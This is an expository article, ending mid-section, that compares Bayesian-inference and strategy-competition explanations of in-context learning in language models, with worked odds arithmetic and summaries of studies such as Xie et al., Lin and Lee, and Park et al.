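# Bayesian and competition accounts of in-context learning in language models

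## In-context learning and the arithmetic of changing belief

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behaviour caused by examples or other material in its prompt, while the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed. For example, a user can type a few English sentences with their French translations, add another English sentence, and get it back in French without retraining the model. One family of explanations treats the model as if it were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief. Another treats the model's output as the result of competition between what the model learned in training and the patterns in the prompt. Both kinds of explanation matter most when the training and the prompt disagree.

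*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2025) gives a small example of a prompt that conflicts with the training text. The prompt contains two lines of arithmetic, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, followed by the problem 8 − 3. The two lines make sense if the minus sign means "add", which would make the answer 11, but nearly every minus sign in the training text means "subtract", which would make it 5. GPT-4 and three comparable models answered 11, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered 5. Why are two lines enough for one model and too few for another, and could anyone have predicted how many lines a model would need?

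### What a language model does with examples

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities come from pre-training, in which a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers can then fine-tune the model by adjusting the weights further on a smaller, specialised set of texts, but in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged.

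*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished line "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't specify the task, and "a physicist" would also be a reasonable continuation, but the two earlier lines make a nationality the likely one.

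The term "in-context learning" became common with Brown, Mann and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They sorted prompts by the number of worked examples, or shots. Zero-shot prompts held only an instruction, one-shot prompts added a single example, and few-shot prompts typically held 10 to 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. In a footnote, they left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists several interpretations, including Bayesian inference and gradient descent (the step-by-step error correction used in training).

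The prior is what the model favours, as a result of its training, before it processes the examples. It can affect the model's answer even when the input fully determines the correct one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text.

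### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule tells us how far a piece of evidence should move us from one explanation towards another, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the observed evidence, and the likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under the other. The posterior is the belief after taking the evidence into account. Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Bayesian Updating*, work through a medical case with rough figures. Marfan syndrome affects 1 person in 15,000, and certain eye problems occur in 70% of people who have it and 7% of people who don't. The eye problems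 therefore multiply the odds of having the syndrome by ten, to about 1 to 1,500. Despite this strong evidence, the patient still almost certainly doesn't have the syndrome.

For a prompt with examples, take the two hypotheses to be the context's rule (minus means "add") and the prior's rule (minus means "subtract"). Each example contributes a likelihood ratio of its own and the ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

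log-odds after N examples = prior log-odds + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N

Each r is the natural logarithm of one example's likelihood ratio. Log-odds of zero mean that the two rules are equally probable, and positive log-odds mean that the context's rule is more probable. Adding the terms requires conditional independence, which means that once we fix the rule, one example carries no further information about another. Three near-copies of the same example would break this condition and should count for less than three independent examples. If the condition holds, the order of the examples doesn't affect the total, a property called exchangeability.

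To get back from log-odds L to a probability p, we use the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The curve is steepest at L = 0, where p is one half, and nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1. The same amount of evidence therefore changes the probability more near one half than near 0 or 1. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* starts from even odds and applies five pieces of evidence, each favouring a hypothesis 2 to 1. Each piece adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the probability rises by less each time, from 50% to 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97%.

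### Where the balance tips

Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 against the context's rule, and each example favours that rule 3 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Examples | Odds for the context's rule | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | −3.50 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | −2.40 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | −1.30 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | −0.20 | 45% |
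| 5 | 243 to 99 | +0.90 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | +2.00 | 88% |
| 7 | 2,187 to 99 | +3.10 | 96% |

The crossing point, written N*, is the number of examples at which the context's rule becomes as probable as the prior's rule. Here the log-odds start at −ln 99 and rise by ln 3 with each example, so N* = ln 99 / ln 3, or about 4.2. Examples come in whole numbers, so the context's rule first becomes the more probable of the two at the fifth example.

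The fifth example raises the probability by 26 percentage points and the first by only 2, although both provide equally strong evidence. If the software always picks the more probable answer, the first four examples don't change its output, and the fifth flips it. A sudden switch in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that something sudden happened inside the model, because a steady accumulation of evidence can produce the same switch.

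By the same formula, multiplying the prior odds against a hypothesis by ten delays the crossing point by only about two examples, and even with a prior of one in a million, the crossing comes at the thirteenth. The strength of the examples matters more, since half as many are needed if each favours the hypothesis by 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. This may be why the minus-sign prompt needs so few examples. If the sign means subtraction, "7 − 4 = 11" is an error of a kind that is rare in print. If each such line favoured addition by 1,000 to 1, and the prior odds on addition were 1 to 100,000, addition would have a probability of about 1% after one line and 91% after two.

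Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply this arithmetic to real language models, with an adjustment that makes evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples. They use a model's "belief" in a rule as a name for the probability the model gives to the answer that fits the rule. This measure assumes that the answer identifies the rule, which would be false for a prompt where two rules give the same answer.

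### Describing behaviour and describing mechanism

People who say that a language model "does Bayesian inference" can mean quite different things. The weaker claim is that the model's answers change with the examples as Bayes' rule prescribes, which anyone can check by recording the answers. The stronger claim is that the network computes something like the rule, with an internal quantity that acts as the log-odds and shifts as examples come in. To test this, researchers have to look inside the network and interfere with it.

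Another claim is that two internal processes compete, one supplying habits learned in pre-training and the other picking up patterns from the prompt. This claim is easy to confuse with the Bayesian ones because they share vocabulary. For example, *Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory* (Chang, Kaya and Chang, 2025) describes in-context learning as "Bayesian competition" between pre-trained priors and context-driven patterns. But hypotheses always compete under Bayes' rule, since one can gain probability only if others lose it, and a single process could calculate all the probabilities. Showing that there are two processes would require a different kind of evidence, such as disabling one and finding that the other still works.

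Ku and colleagues sort such claims using three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr. The first concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be, the second what procedure the system follows, and the third how its physical parts carry out that procedure. Systems that face the same problem can follow different procedures. Aerodynamics constrains every bird that flies, for instance, but some species flap and others soar. A Bayesian model belongs mainly to the first level, and Ku and colleagues argue that it can be useful even when the system only roughly approximates it, because the deviations show researchers what still needs a mechanical explanation. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) makes the related point that using a formalism does not commit anyone to any one of these levels.

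The inference from behaviour to mechanism is the weakest step in the Bayesian account. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports Gabriel Poesia's objection to the argument of Xie and colleagues. An ideal Bayesian predictor would learn from examples and achieve the best possible score, but it doesn't follow that every model with that score behaves the same way.

In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, the prompt is a long string of words that traces a random walk over a hidden map, and the model has to continue with a word that neighbours the last one on the map. Accuracy rises sharply once the string is long enough. Some researchers attributed this to inference about the map, and others to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan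 and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two maps, a grid with 24 links and a ring with 16. The model needed more context to favour the grid, which they count as evidence against copying. This part of their case looks weak, since a copier would also need a longer walk to encounter 24 links than 16.

Their interventions provide stronger evidence. When they transplanted late-stage activations (the network's internal signals) from a run on one map into a run on the other, the preference for the first map transferred almost completely. In the latest stages, it extended even to links that had never appeared in the second prompt, which copying from that prompt can't explain. They conclude that copying and inference about the map operate together. The result comes from one model on a toy task, but a curve of accuracy against prompt length could not have provided this evidence.

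### Where the accounts part

The most basic dispute is whether language models follow Bayes' rule when they update in context. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that they generally do not, but Bigelow and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between their Bayesian model's predictions and the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on held-out data. These results are compatible, because an S-shaped curve can fit behaviour closely even if the language model violates the rule. The fitted model has four adjustable constants and describes averages over many prompts, whereas Bayes' rule has stricter requirements, such as that the order of independent examples make no difference.

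The accounts also differ on whether context can always override the prior. In the simple arithmetic it can, because the total must eventually pass zero if every example adds at least some fixed amount. But no amount of evidence can change a prior of exactly zero, as Arbital notes, and context can also fail to override the prior if each example adds less than the one before. If each example in the table were worth half as much as the previous one, the examples could never add more than 2.2 in total, which is less than the starting deficit of 4.6. A model that keeps to its old rule after a hundred examples might be in either situation, or might just need more examples, and its answers alone may not reveal which.

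The remaining question is whether anyone can predict the switch from a measurement of distance. Bigelow and colleagues fit the constants in their formula to some of the model's behaviour, then predict the rest. Chang and colleagues propose using the geometry of the model's internal vector space instead. Their score combines how densely the relevant patterns cluster, how far the context's pattern lies from the model's default, and the number of examples. They expect behaviour to change when the score passes a threshold. If researchers could use the score to predict the crossing point for a new task before watching the model attempt it, it would explain where the prior and the strength of each example come from, which the odds formula does not.

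## In-context learning as inference about a hidden task

In the theory Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, both inputs to the odds formula come from the training text. In their view, a language model's prior reflects how common each kind of document was there, and an example's strength depends on how differently the competing kinds of document would have continued at that point.

### Why predicting text involves inference

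A language model will predict the next word of a document better if it can work out what kind of document it is. In a short online biography, for example, the subject's name usually comes first, then a nationality, then an occupation, while recipes and match reports follow other patterns. Xie and colleagues call the hidden document type a latent concept. In their model of training text, a random process picks a concept θ with probability p(θ), the prior, and then generates the whole document from that concept. The tokens come from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random through unseen states and emits one token at each. The concept determines how likely each move is.

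The training text carries no labels to identify the concept behind each document, so the best possible predictor has to average over all of them:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The integral weights the prediction under each concept by that concept's posterior probability given the prompt. With a finite list of concepts, the integral is a weighted sum. If the examples shift nearly all the posterior probability onto one concept, the expression reduces to that concept's prediction, and the predictor performs the task in the prompt.

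Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes in-context learning as amortized inference, in which training does the heavy computation once and each later pass through the network approximates the answer that Bayes' rule would give. In one of Zhao's examples, the hidden task is a linear function with normally distributed coefficients and noise. The exact Bayesian prediction is then the same as that of ridge regression, a standard fitting method that shrinks the coefficients towards zero. A network that had learned only ridge regression would therefore give the Bayesian answers without representing any probabilities.

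### How the posterior concentrates

A prompt that lists examples is unusual compared with the training text. In a list of people and their nationalities, "German" might be followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", but in a biography it might be followed by "physicist" and rarely by another person's name. The usual theorem that posteriors converge to the truth assumes that observations are independent or come from the same distribution as the model. A prompt meets neither condition, so Xie and colleagues needed a new proof.

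Call the concept behind the examples θ*, and compare it with a rival θ through the average log-likelihood ratio over n examples:

r_n(θ) = (1/n) ln [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

In the integral, the rival's weight relative to θ* is the ratio of their priors multiplied by exp(n · r_n(θ)). For θ*, r_n is zero, so the exponential stays at 1. If r_n settles at a negative number −c for the rival, its exponential is about e^(−cn), which shrinks by the same proportion with each example. Once every rival's weight has shrunk away like this, only θ* contributes to the prediction.

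What remains is to show that r_n settles below zero, and this depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true source P and a rival Q, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

This is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of P when the data come from P. It is never negative, and is zero only if P and Q assign the same probabilities. Suppose a name leads to a nationality 80% of the time and to an occupation 20% of the time under the context's rule, and the rival rule reverses these figures. A nationality then multiplies the odds for the context's rule by four, and an occupation divides them by four. On average, an example adds 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4, or about 0.83, to the log-odds.

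The awkward joins between examples can work against this evidence, because they might happen to look less strange under the rival concept. The distinguishability condition requires the evidence to outweigh them for every rival θ:

Σ_j KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The sum runs over the tokens of one example. The two ε terms allow for the worst-case mismatch at the start of an example and at the delimiter between examples. If the condition holds, the predictor's top answer converges to the best possible answer as the number of examples goes to infinity. Longer examples make the condition easier to satisfy because each extra token can add evidence while the ε terms stay the same. Tokens in both the question and the answer count, so "Marie Curie was" is already some evidence for a biography.

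When a rival fails the condition, the posterior may never rule it out. But such a rival makes nearly the same predictions as θ*, so confusing the two adds only limited error. Xie and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, this extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens from an equal mixture of five concepts. They trained small transformers (the network design behind the GPT models) and LSTMs (an older design that reads text one token at a time). Both became more accurate when prompts contained more examples and longer ones. Extra examples did not help transformers trained on a single concept or on random sequences. In-context learning also failed on prompts from five concepts that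 were absent from the training data. These 2021 experiments showed that ordinary next-token prediction on text with hidden concepts can be enough to produce in-context learning.

One result from the same experiments is awkward for the theory. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer answered 81% of questions correctly and an LSTM answered 96%, although the LSTM's prediction loss on held-out documents was slightly higher (1.35 against 1.33). An exact Bayesian predictor would have a single accuracy. The two networks came about equally close to it on ordinary documents but differed considerably in their accuracy on prompts, as one would expect from Poesia's objection.

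Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This is weaker evidence against the Bayesian account than it looks, because examples concatenated in a prompt are not independent under a hidden Markov model, and even an exact Bayesian predictor could therefore be sensitive to their order.

### How many examples a switch takes

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many examples and gives no number for the crossing point, but the formula for N* still gives an estimate if the KL divergence takes the place of a fixed amount of evidence per example:

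N* ≈ ln(prior odds against the context's rule) / (KL divergence per example)

With prior odds of 99 to 1 against the rule and a divergence of 0.83, N* is about 5.5, so the switch should come around the sixth example. If every example had favoured the rule by 4 to 1, the switch would have come at the fourth. The formula gives an average, so the switch will come later in a prompt that begins with two misleading examples.

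The mismatch at the joins between examples can reduce the denominator by at most ε_start + ε_delim. In that worst case, N* grows without limit as this sum approaches the divergence. An unnatural prompt format could therefore delay a switch even if the examples carry the same information. Experimenters can check this by rewriting a prompt to look more like ordinary text.

The divergence is defined for a pair of rules, so the strength of an example as evidence depends on which two rules are being compared. The line "7 − 4 = 11" is strong evidence for "minus means add" over "minus means subtract", but it can't distinguish "minus means add" from "minus means add when both numbers are below ten". For that second pair, single-digit examples have a divergence of zero, so adding more of them will never produce a crossing. Zhao makes the general point that many rules agree on any finite set of examples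 but disagree on the next question, so the prior has to determine which one the predictor uses.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove a result for finite numbers of examples that has almost the same form. They consider a mixture of several families of tasks and bound the error that comes from not knowing which family is the right one. One part of their bound is proportional to

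(prior odds against the true family) × e^(−Dk/2)

where k is the number of examples and D is the smallest average evidence per example against any wrong family. The exponential cancels the prior odds when k = 2 ln(prior odds)/D, twice the simple estimate. Since this is an upper bound that also has to cover unlucky prompts, the two figures agree reasonably well.

### Retrieving a known task and learning a new one

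Choosing from a fixed list of concepts can't explain how a model learns a rule that has no counterpart in its training. Lin and Lee (2024) extend the theory to this case in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. Their tasks are linear functions, y = w · x, and each task has its own typical inputs. The training tasks form groups, and the tasks in each group are scattered around a centre.

Bayes' rule then has two effects. It re-weights the groups, so that the ones that fit the examples gain probability, and it shifts each group's centre towards the function that the examples suggest. In one dimension, with inputs of typical size 1, the shifted centre after k examples is about

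(w_group + kδ · w_examples) / (1 + kδ)

where δ is the variance of tasks within a group divided by the variance of the noise in the labels. In Lin and Lee's standard setting δ is 1/16, so the centre moves halfway to the new function after 16 examples. Re-weighting usually acts sooner, because the odds between groups change exponentially with the number of examples. With few examples the predictor mostly retrieves a known task, and with many it learns the new one.

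Retrieval can pick the wrong task, and then more examples make performance worse before they make it better. Lin and Lee call this initial rise in error early ascent. In their one-dimensional case, the first group has inputs around +1 and a slope of −1, and the second has inputs around −1 and a slope of +1. The new task has the first group's inputs but the second group's slope. With the noise levels they chose, an example's input favours the first group by about 2 units of log-odds on average, while its label favours the second by only about 1. Each example therefore adds an average of about one unit in favour of the first group, which has the wrong slope. The error falls only after the shifting effect has moved that group's slope towards +1.

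Lin and Lee use this to explain why GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. In the original GPT-3 results, it scored 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues saw a similar dip in GINC and attributed it to the distracting format of the prompt. The LAMBADA scores fit either explanation. Lin and Lee also give a more specific example, a GPT-3.5 prompt that paired the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation and then asked the same question about a banana. The model answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. The input looked like a question to answer, and one example of translation wasn't enough to outweigh that. This was a single prompt, not a systematic test.

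Their experiment with GPT-4 bears more directly on switching. The examples in the prompt followed an altered version of addition, so that the prior favoured one answer and the context another. Lin and Lee report error rates under both rules, which translate into these shares of matching answers:

| Examples | Matches ordinary addition | Matches the altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
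| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

The first two examples followed the altered rule, but they made GPT-4 better at ordinary addition. The altered rule overtook ordinary addition between the fourth and eighth examples. The theory predicts this sequence of retrieval followed by learning. It also predicts that examples with random labels will help at first, by identifying a familiar task, and do harm later. Earlier work had found random labels almost as good as correct ones for up to 32 examples, but when Lin and Lee used longer prompts, the error with random labels rose.

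The table fits the simple formula for N* less well. If every example supplied the same evidence, the log-odds between the two rules would rise in a straight line. The log-odds calculated from the table rise by about 1.3 per example between the second and fourth examples, but by only 0.05 per example between the eighth and sixteenth. Later examples may carry less weight, as Bigelow and colleagues assume in their formula. Or most prompts may have switched early while a few hardly moved, a difference the average would hide. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

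### How close trained networks come to exact Bayes

All of this describes an ideal predictor, and a trained network may fall short of it. For squared error, Wakayama and Suzuki split a network's total error on in-context tasks into two parts:

total error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the exact Bayesian one. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even a perfect Bayesian predictor would have after the same examples. Better training can shrink the Bayes gap but not the posterior variance, which falls only with more examples. A model that keeps to its old rule after several examples may therefore be doing so because it processes the evidence badly or because the evidence is still too weak.

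They proved an upper limit on the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. The limit falls as training prompts become more numerous or longer. They then trained a more standard network, built like GPT-2, on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks. A formula with both the number and the length of the training prompts accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only one of them accounted for 3% or less. With enough training, the network's error stayed close to the exact Bayesian error. After a few examples, it also approached the error of a predictor that knew the task family in advance. Adding noise to the labels slowed this approach, as expected if noise reduces the evidence in each example.

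Wakayama and Suzuki's title is stronger than their result. The split into two parts holds for any bounded predictor, however far from Bayesian, so it can't show that a network performs Bayesian inference. It measures how far a network's answers are from Bayesian ones, but it requires writing down a prior, which nobody can do for a model trained on the internet.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested the Bayesian view harder by using it to predict failures. They trained transformers on artificial sequences in which every symbol stood for a pair of coordinates, each following its own random process. At test time they scrambled the symbols so that the coordinates were no longer independent. A Bayesian predictor that knows only the training family cannot recover from this, however long the sequence. Feder and Urbanke calculated that its excess loss would level off at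 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the excess loss was 2.309 for the transformer and 2.299 for the exact Bayesian predictor on the same sequences. A flexible learner that did not assume independent coordinates could have adapted to the scrambled symbols.

In another test, the source changed after 256 tokens without any signal. The transformer recovered about as slowly as a Bayesian predictor that assumes the source never changes. At 1,024 tokens, the transformer's extra loss was 0.350 bits, compared with a prediction of 0.345. If language models behave the same way, a long stretch of one pattern in a prompt should slow their adaptation to a later pattern.

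The match depended on network size and the amount of training. When the pairing of coordinates changed from one sequence to the next, so that the network had to discover it each time, two-layer transformers did about as badly as a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairing. Eight-layer networks with more training came within 0.003 bits of the exact answer. All of these networks are small, with at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols. Feder and Urbanke also point out that equal loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

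### Rare tasks and simple tasks

If the prior comes from the training text, then changing the mixture of tasks in training should change how quickly a model learns from a prompt. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove that the remaining uncertainty about the true task after T examples is at most roughly proportional to

ln(1 / prior density of the task) / T

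plus a term that hardly depends on the prior. This is the same trade between prior and evidence as in the formula for N*, but it also covers tasks that vary continuously instead of forming a list.

The shape of the prior matters most for unusual tasks. Under a normal prior, the negative logarithm of the prior density grows with the square of a task's distance from the centre. Under a heavy-tailed prior, which gives extreme cases more probability, it grows only with the logarithm of the distance. For a task ten units from the centre, this quantity is of the order of 100 for a normal prior and 9 for a typical heavy-tailed one, so the normal prior could require about ten times as many examples.

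Because a heavy-tailed distribution is so spread out, a network needs more training tasks to learn it properly. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression tasks drawn from normal and heavy-tailed distributions. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, the networks with normal priors did better on tasks near the centre, and those with heavy-tailed priors did better far from it. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed networks lost their advantage. Azizian and Hasan suggest that training text with a long tail of rare tasks might improve in-context learning in the same way, but all their experiments were numerical.

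A preference for one rule over another can also arise when their priors are equal. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on an equal mixture of two kinds of random sequence. In one kind, each symbol depended only on the symbol before it, and in the other it depended on the previous three. The three-symbol rule can reproduce any sequence the one-symbol rule produces, so it always fits at least as well. Yet on sequences generated by the one-symbol rule, the transformers used that simpler rule.

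Bayes' rule accounts for this through the likelihood. A flexible hypothesis has to spread its probability over many possible sequences, which leaves less for the one that actually occurs. For long sequences, the log-likelihood of a rule that looks back s symbols is approximately

(quality of the best fit) − ½ V^s (V − 1) ln T

where V is the number of different symbols and T is the length of the sequence. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, the penalty on the three-symbol rule exceeds the penalty on the one-symbol rule by about 137 units of log-odds. If the complicated rule is the true one, its advantage in fit grows in proportion to T while the penalty grows only with ln T, so it eventually wins. Suppose that it fits each symbol better by 0.5 units. It would then overtake the simple rule after roughly 270 symbols. An observer would see a model hold on to one rule for a long time and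 then switch, and might well put this down to a strong prior, although the prior odds were even.

The preference depends on the training mixture. When Deora and colleagues trained networks only on the complicated sequences, the networks did not use the simpler rule on simpler sequences. They also gave GPT-4 strings of zeros and ones with labels that fitted both of two rules, one that copied the first digit and one that took the majority of three others. On questions where the rules gave different answers, GPT-4 tended to follow the copying rule. This is weaker evidence for a preference for simplicity, because copying the first item is probably also much more common in GPT-4's training text than taking the majority of three particular digits.

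### Real text and tidy concepts

One objection is that people don't write by first drawing a concept from a list. Real documents mix subjects, change style and quote one another, and they may have no definite number of underlying concepts.

Part of the Bayesian case survives this. Training on next-token prediction always has the same ideal solution, which is to match the true probability of each token given the text before it. If the text comes from a mixture of hidden sources, those probabilities are exactly the posterior average in the integral. If it doesn't, they are still the target of training, but there is no posterior over tasks, and so no prior odds and no N*. The estimate of when behaviour switches therefore relies on hidden tasks more heavily than the general claim about prediction does. The individual results also differ in what they assume:

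| Result | Assumption about hidden tasks | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence to the right concept (Xie and colleagues) | The prompt's concept is one of the training concepts | Text from hidden Markov models, which the predictor fits exactly |
| Retrieval, then learning (Lin and Lee) | Groups of linear tasks | An ideal predictor and noise-free labels in the prompt |
| Fast identification of the task family (Wakayama and Suzuki) | A finite number of families, including the true one | Examples favour the true family on average |
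| Learning speed set by the prior (Azizian and Hasan) | Tasks may be discrete or continuous | An ideal predictor |
| Preference for simple rules (Deora and colleagues) | Simple and complex classes, both present in training | Long sequences and an ideal predictor |
| Losses predicted in bits (Feder and Urbanke) | A family and prior that the researchers specify | New random parameters for every training sequence |

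Azizian and Hasan's setting is the closest to real text, because it needs no finite list of tasks and allows long-range dependence within a document. Their result still assumes that a hidden task underlies each sequence. If the training distribution gives that task zero probability, the error does not vanish with more examples.

The argument from ideal prediction would have a more serious problem even if text did come from tidy concepts. The training loss is an average over ordinary documents, and a page of sums in which minus means "add" is extremely rare among them. A network could handle such a page in a thoroughly un-Bayesian way and barely increase its training loss, as the GINC comparison between the LSTM and the transformer suggests. The argument is therefore weakest for prompts that contradict the training text, and only experiments can show how pre-trained models handle them.

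There can also be more than one "ideal predictor". Feder and Urbanke expect their match with exact Bayes to break down when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family. A network that is trained repeatedly on the same limited set of tasks could become Bayesian about that set, in effect memorizing it, or about the wider population that the tasks came from. Azizian and Hasan treat both as Bayes-optimal predictors with different priors. The two would respond differently to the same unfamiliar prompt, so we can't predict a Bayesian model's behaviour until we know which prior it has learned.

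## In-context learning as competition between strategies

Some small transformers memorize their training tasks, while others learn the wider population those tasks were drawn from, and a single network can change from one to the other during training. The competition account starts from this observation and holds that a trained network contains several ways of continuing a prompt, and that its answer depends on how much influence each has.

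### Four ways to continue a sequence

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. Each chain had ten possible states and was defined by a table giving the probability of moving from any state to any other. They drew between 4 and 2,048 random tables and generated each training sequence of 512 states from one of them. They then tested the network on sequences from the training tables and from new ones.

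Four procedures, alone or in combination, account for the network's predictions. Two of them are forms of retrieval, which compares the prompt with every training table and averages the tables' predictions, giving more weight to tables that fit:

p(next state is j) ∝ Σ_n p_n × L_n × T_n(i → j)

Here i is the current state, p_n is the share of training sequences that came from table n, L_n is the likelihood of the prompt under that table, and T_n(i → j) is the table's probability of moving from i to j. Retrieval with token pairs calculates L_n from every move in the prompt, which gives the Bayesian answer for the training mixture. Retrieval with single tokens calculates L_n from how often each state appears, regardless of order.

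Park and colleagues call the other two procedures inference, because they estimate the probabilities from the prompt alone. With single tokens, the probability of a state is simply its share of the prompt. With token pairs it is

p(next state is j) = (1 + moves from i to j) / (k + moves out of i)

where k is the number of states. The added 1 and k keep the estimate close to an even split until the prompt contains enough moves.

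A small invented case shows how far the four can differ. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two equally common training tables. Under the first table the state changes 90% of the time, and under the second 20% of the time. For the prompt ABABABABA, the procedures give these probabilities that the next letter is B:

| | Single tokens | Token pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 55% | 90% |
| Inference | 44% | 83% |

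Both tables produce As and Bs equally often in the long run, so single-token retrieval can't distinguish them and averages their probabilities of a change, 90% and 20%. Pair retrieval puts nearly all its weight on the first table, because the eight changes in the prompt are about 170,000 times as probable under it. Pair inference produces a fairly close prediction without using either table.

### Training time, task diversity and context length

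Park and colleagues used two tests to identify which procedure a network was using. In the first, they shuffled the prompt, which destroys the information in pairs but leaves the single-token counts unchanged. If the predictions hardly changed, the network must have been relying on single tokens. In the second, they gave the network sequences from a new table. If its predictions were closer to the training tables than to an equal number of fresh random ones, the network was retrieving.

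Networks trained on few tables relied on retrieval, while those trained on many used inference. Given enough training and enough tables, the networks also moved from using single tokens to using pairs of tokens. Among networks trained for 839 steps, the error on new tables dropped abruptly when the number of training tables reached about 64.

At intermediate diversity, the network began with retrieval, changed to inference and then slowly went back to retrieval. Pair inference works equally well on old and new tables, but pair retrieval does better on the old ones, which are the only ones the training loss measures. The error on new tables therefore fell and later rose, while the training loss improved smoothly. Other researchers had already seen in-context learning appear and then fade during training, which they call transience.

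At many points in training, a weighted average of the four procedures best described the network. Park and colleagues chose the weights to match the network's outputs on the training tables, and the match was almost perfect. The same weights also predicted the rise and fall of the error on new tables, which is a stronger result because the fit had not used any new tables. Park and colleagues could also reconstruct the training tables from neurons in the feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately) while the network was retrieving, but not while it was using pair inference. This is preliminary evidence that the procedures correspond to something inside the network and don't just summarize its outputs.

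The boundaries between the procedures depend on the network's width and the number of states. When Park and colleagues made the network's internal vectors four times as wide, it needed 16 times as many training tables before pair inference appeared, presumably because a wider network can memorize more tables. With two states instead of ten, each table was so easy to memorize that pair inference almost never took over, even with 2,048 tables. A threshold measured on one network may therefore not apply to another.

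Park and colleagues report that changing the context length alone can also change which procedure determines the output, sometimes sharply. The formulas show why context length matters. Suppose that in a new ten-state chain, state j follows state i half the time. Before the prompt contains any moves out of i, pair inference gives j a probability of 10%. After ten moves out of i, five of them to j, the estimate is 30%, and after 50 moves it is 43%. Pair retrieval can identify a familiar chain after far fewer moves. On an unfamiliar chain, however, a longer prompt only makes pair retrieval put more weight on whichever wrong table fits best.

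### A posterior over two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why a network would ever use a procedure that does worse on its own training tasks. They reduced the strategies to two. The memorizing predictor M applies Bayes' rule with a prior that covers only the D tasks seen in training. The generalizing predictor G applies it with a prior that covers the whole population from which those tasks came. They trained transformers in three settings:

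| Setting | What the network predicts | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | The next ball drawn from an urn | Averages over the urns seen in training | Counts the balls drawn so far |
| Linear regression | The output of a noisy linear function | Averages over the functions seen in training | Ridge regression |
| Classification | The label of an item that also appears in the prompt | Uses item–label pairs stored in training | Takes the label from the prompt |

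Their formula for the network's output is a weighted average of the two:

prediction = w × M + (1 − w) × G

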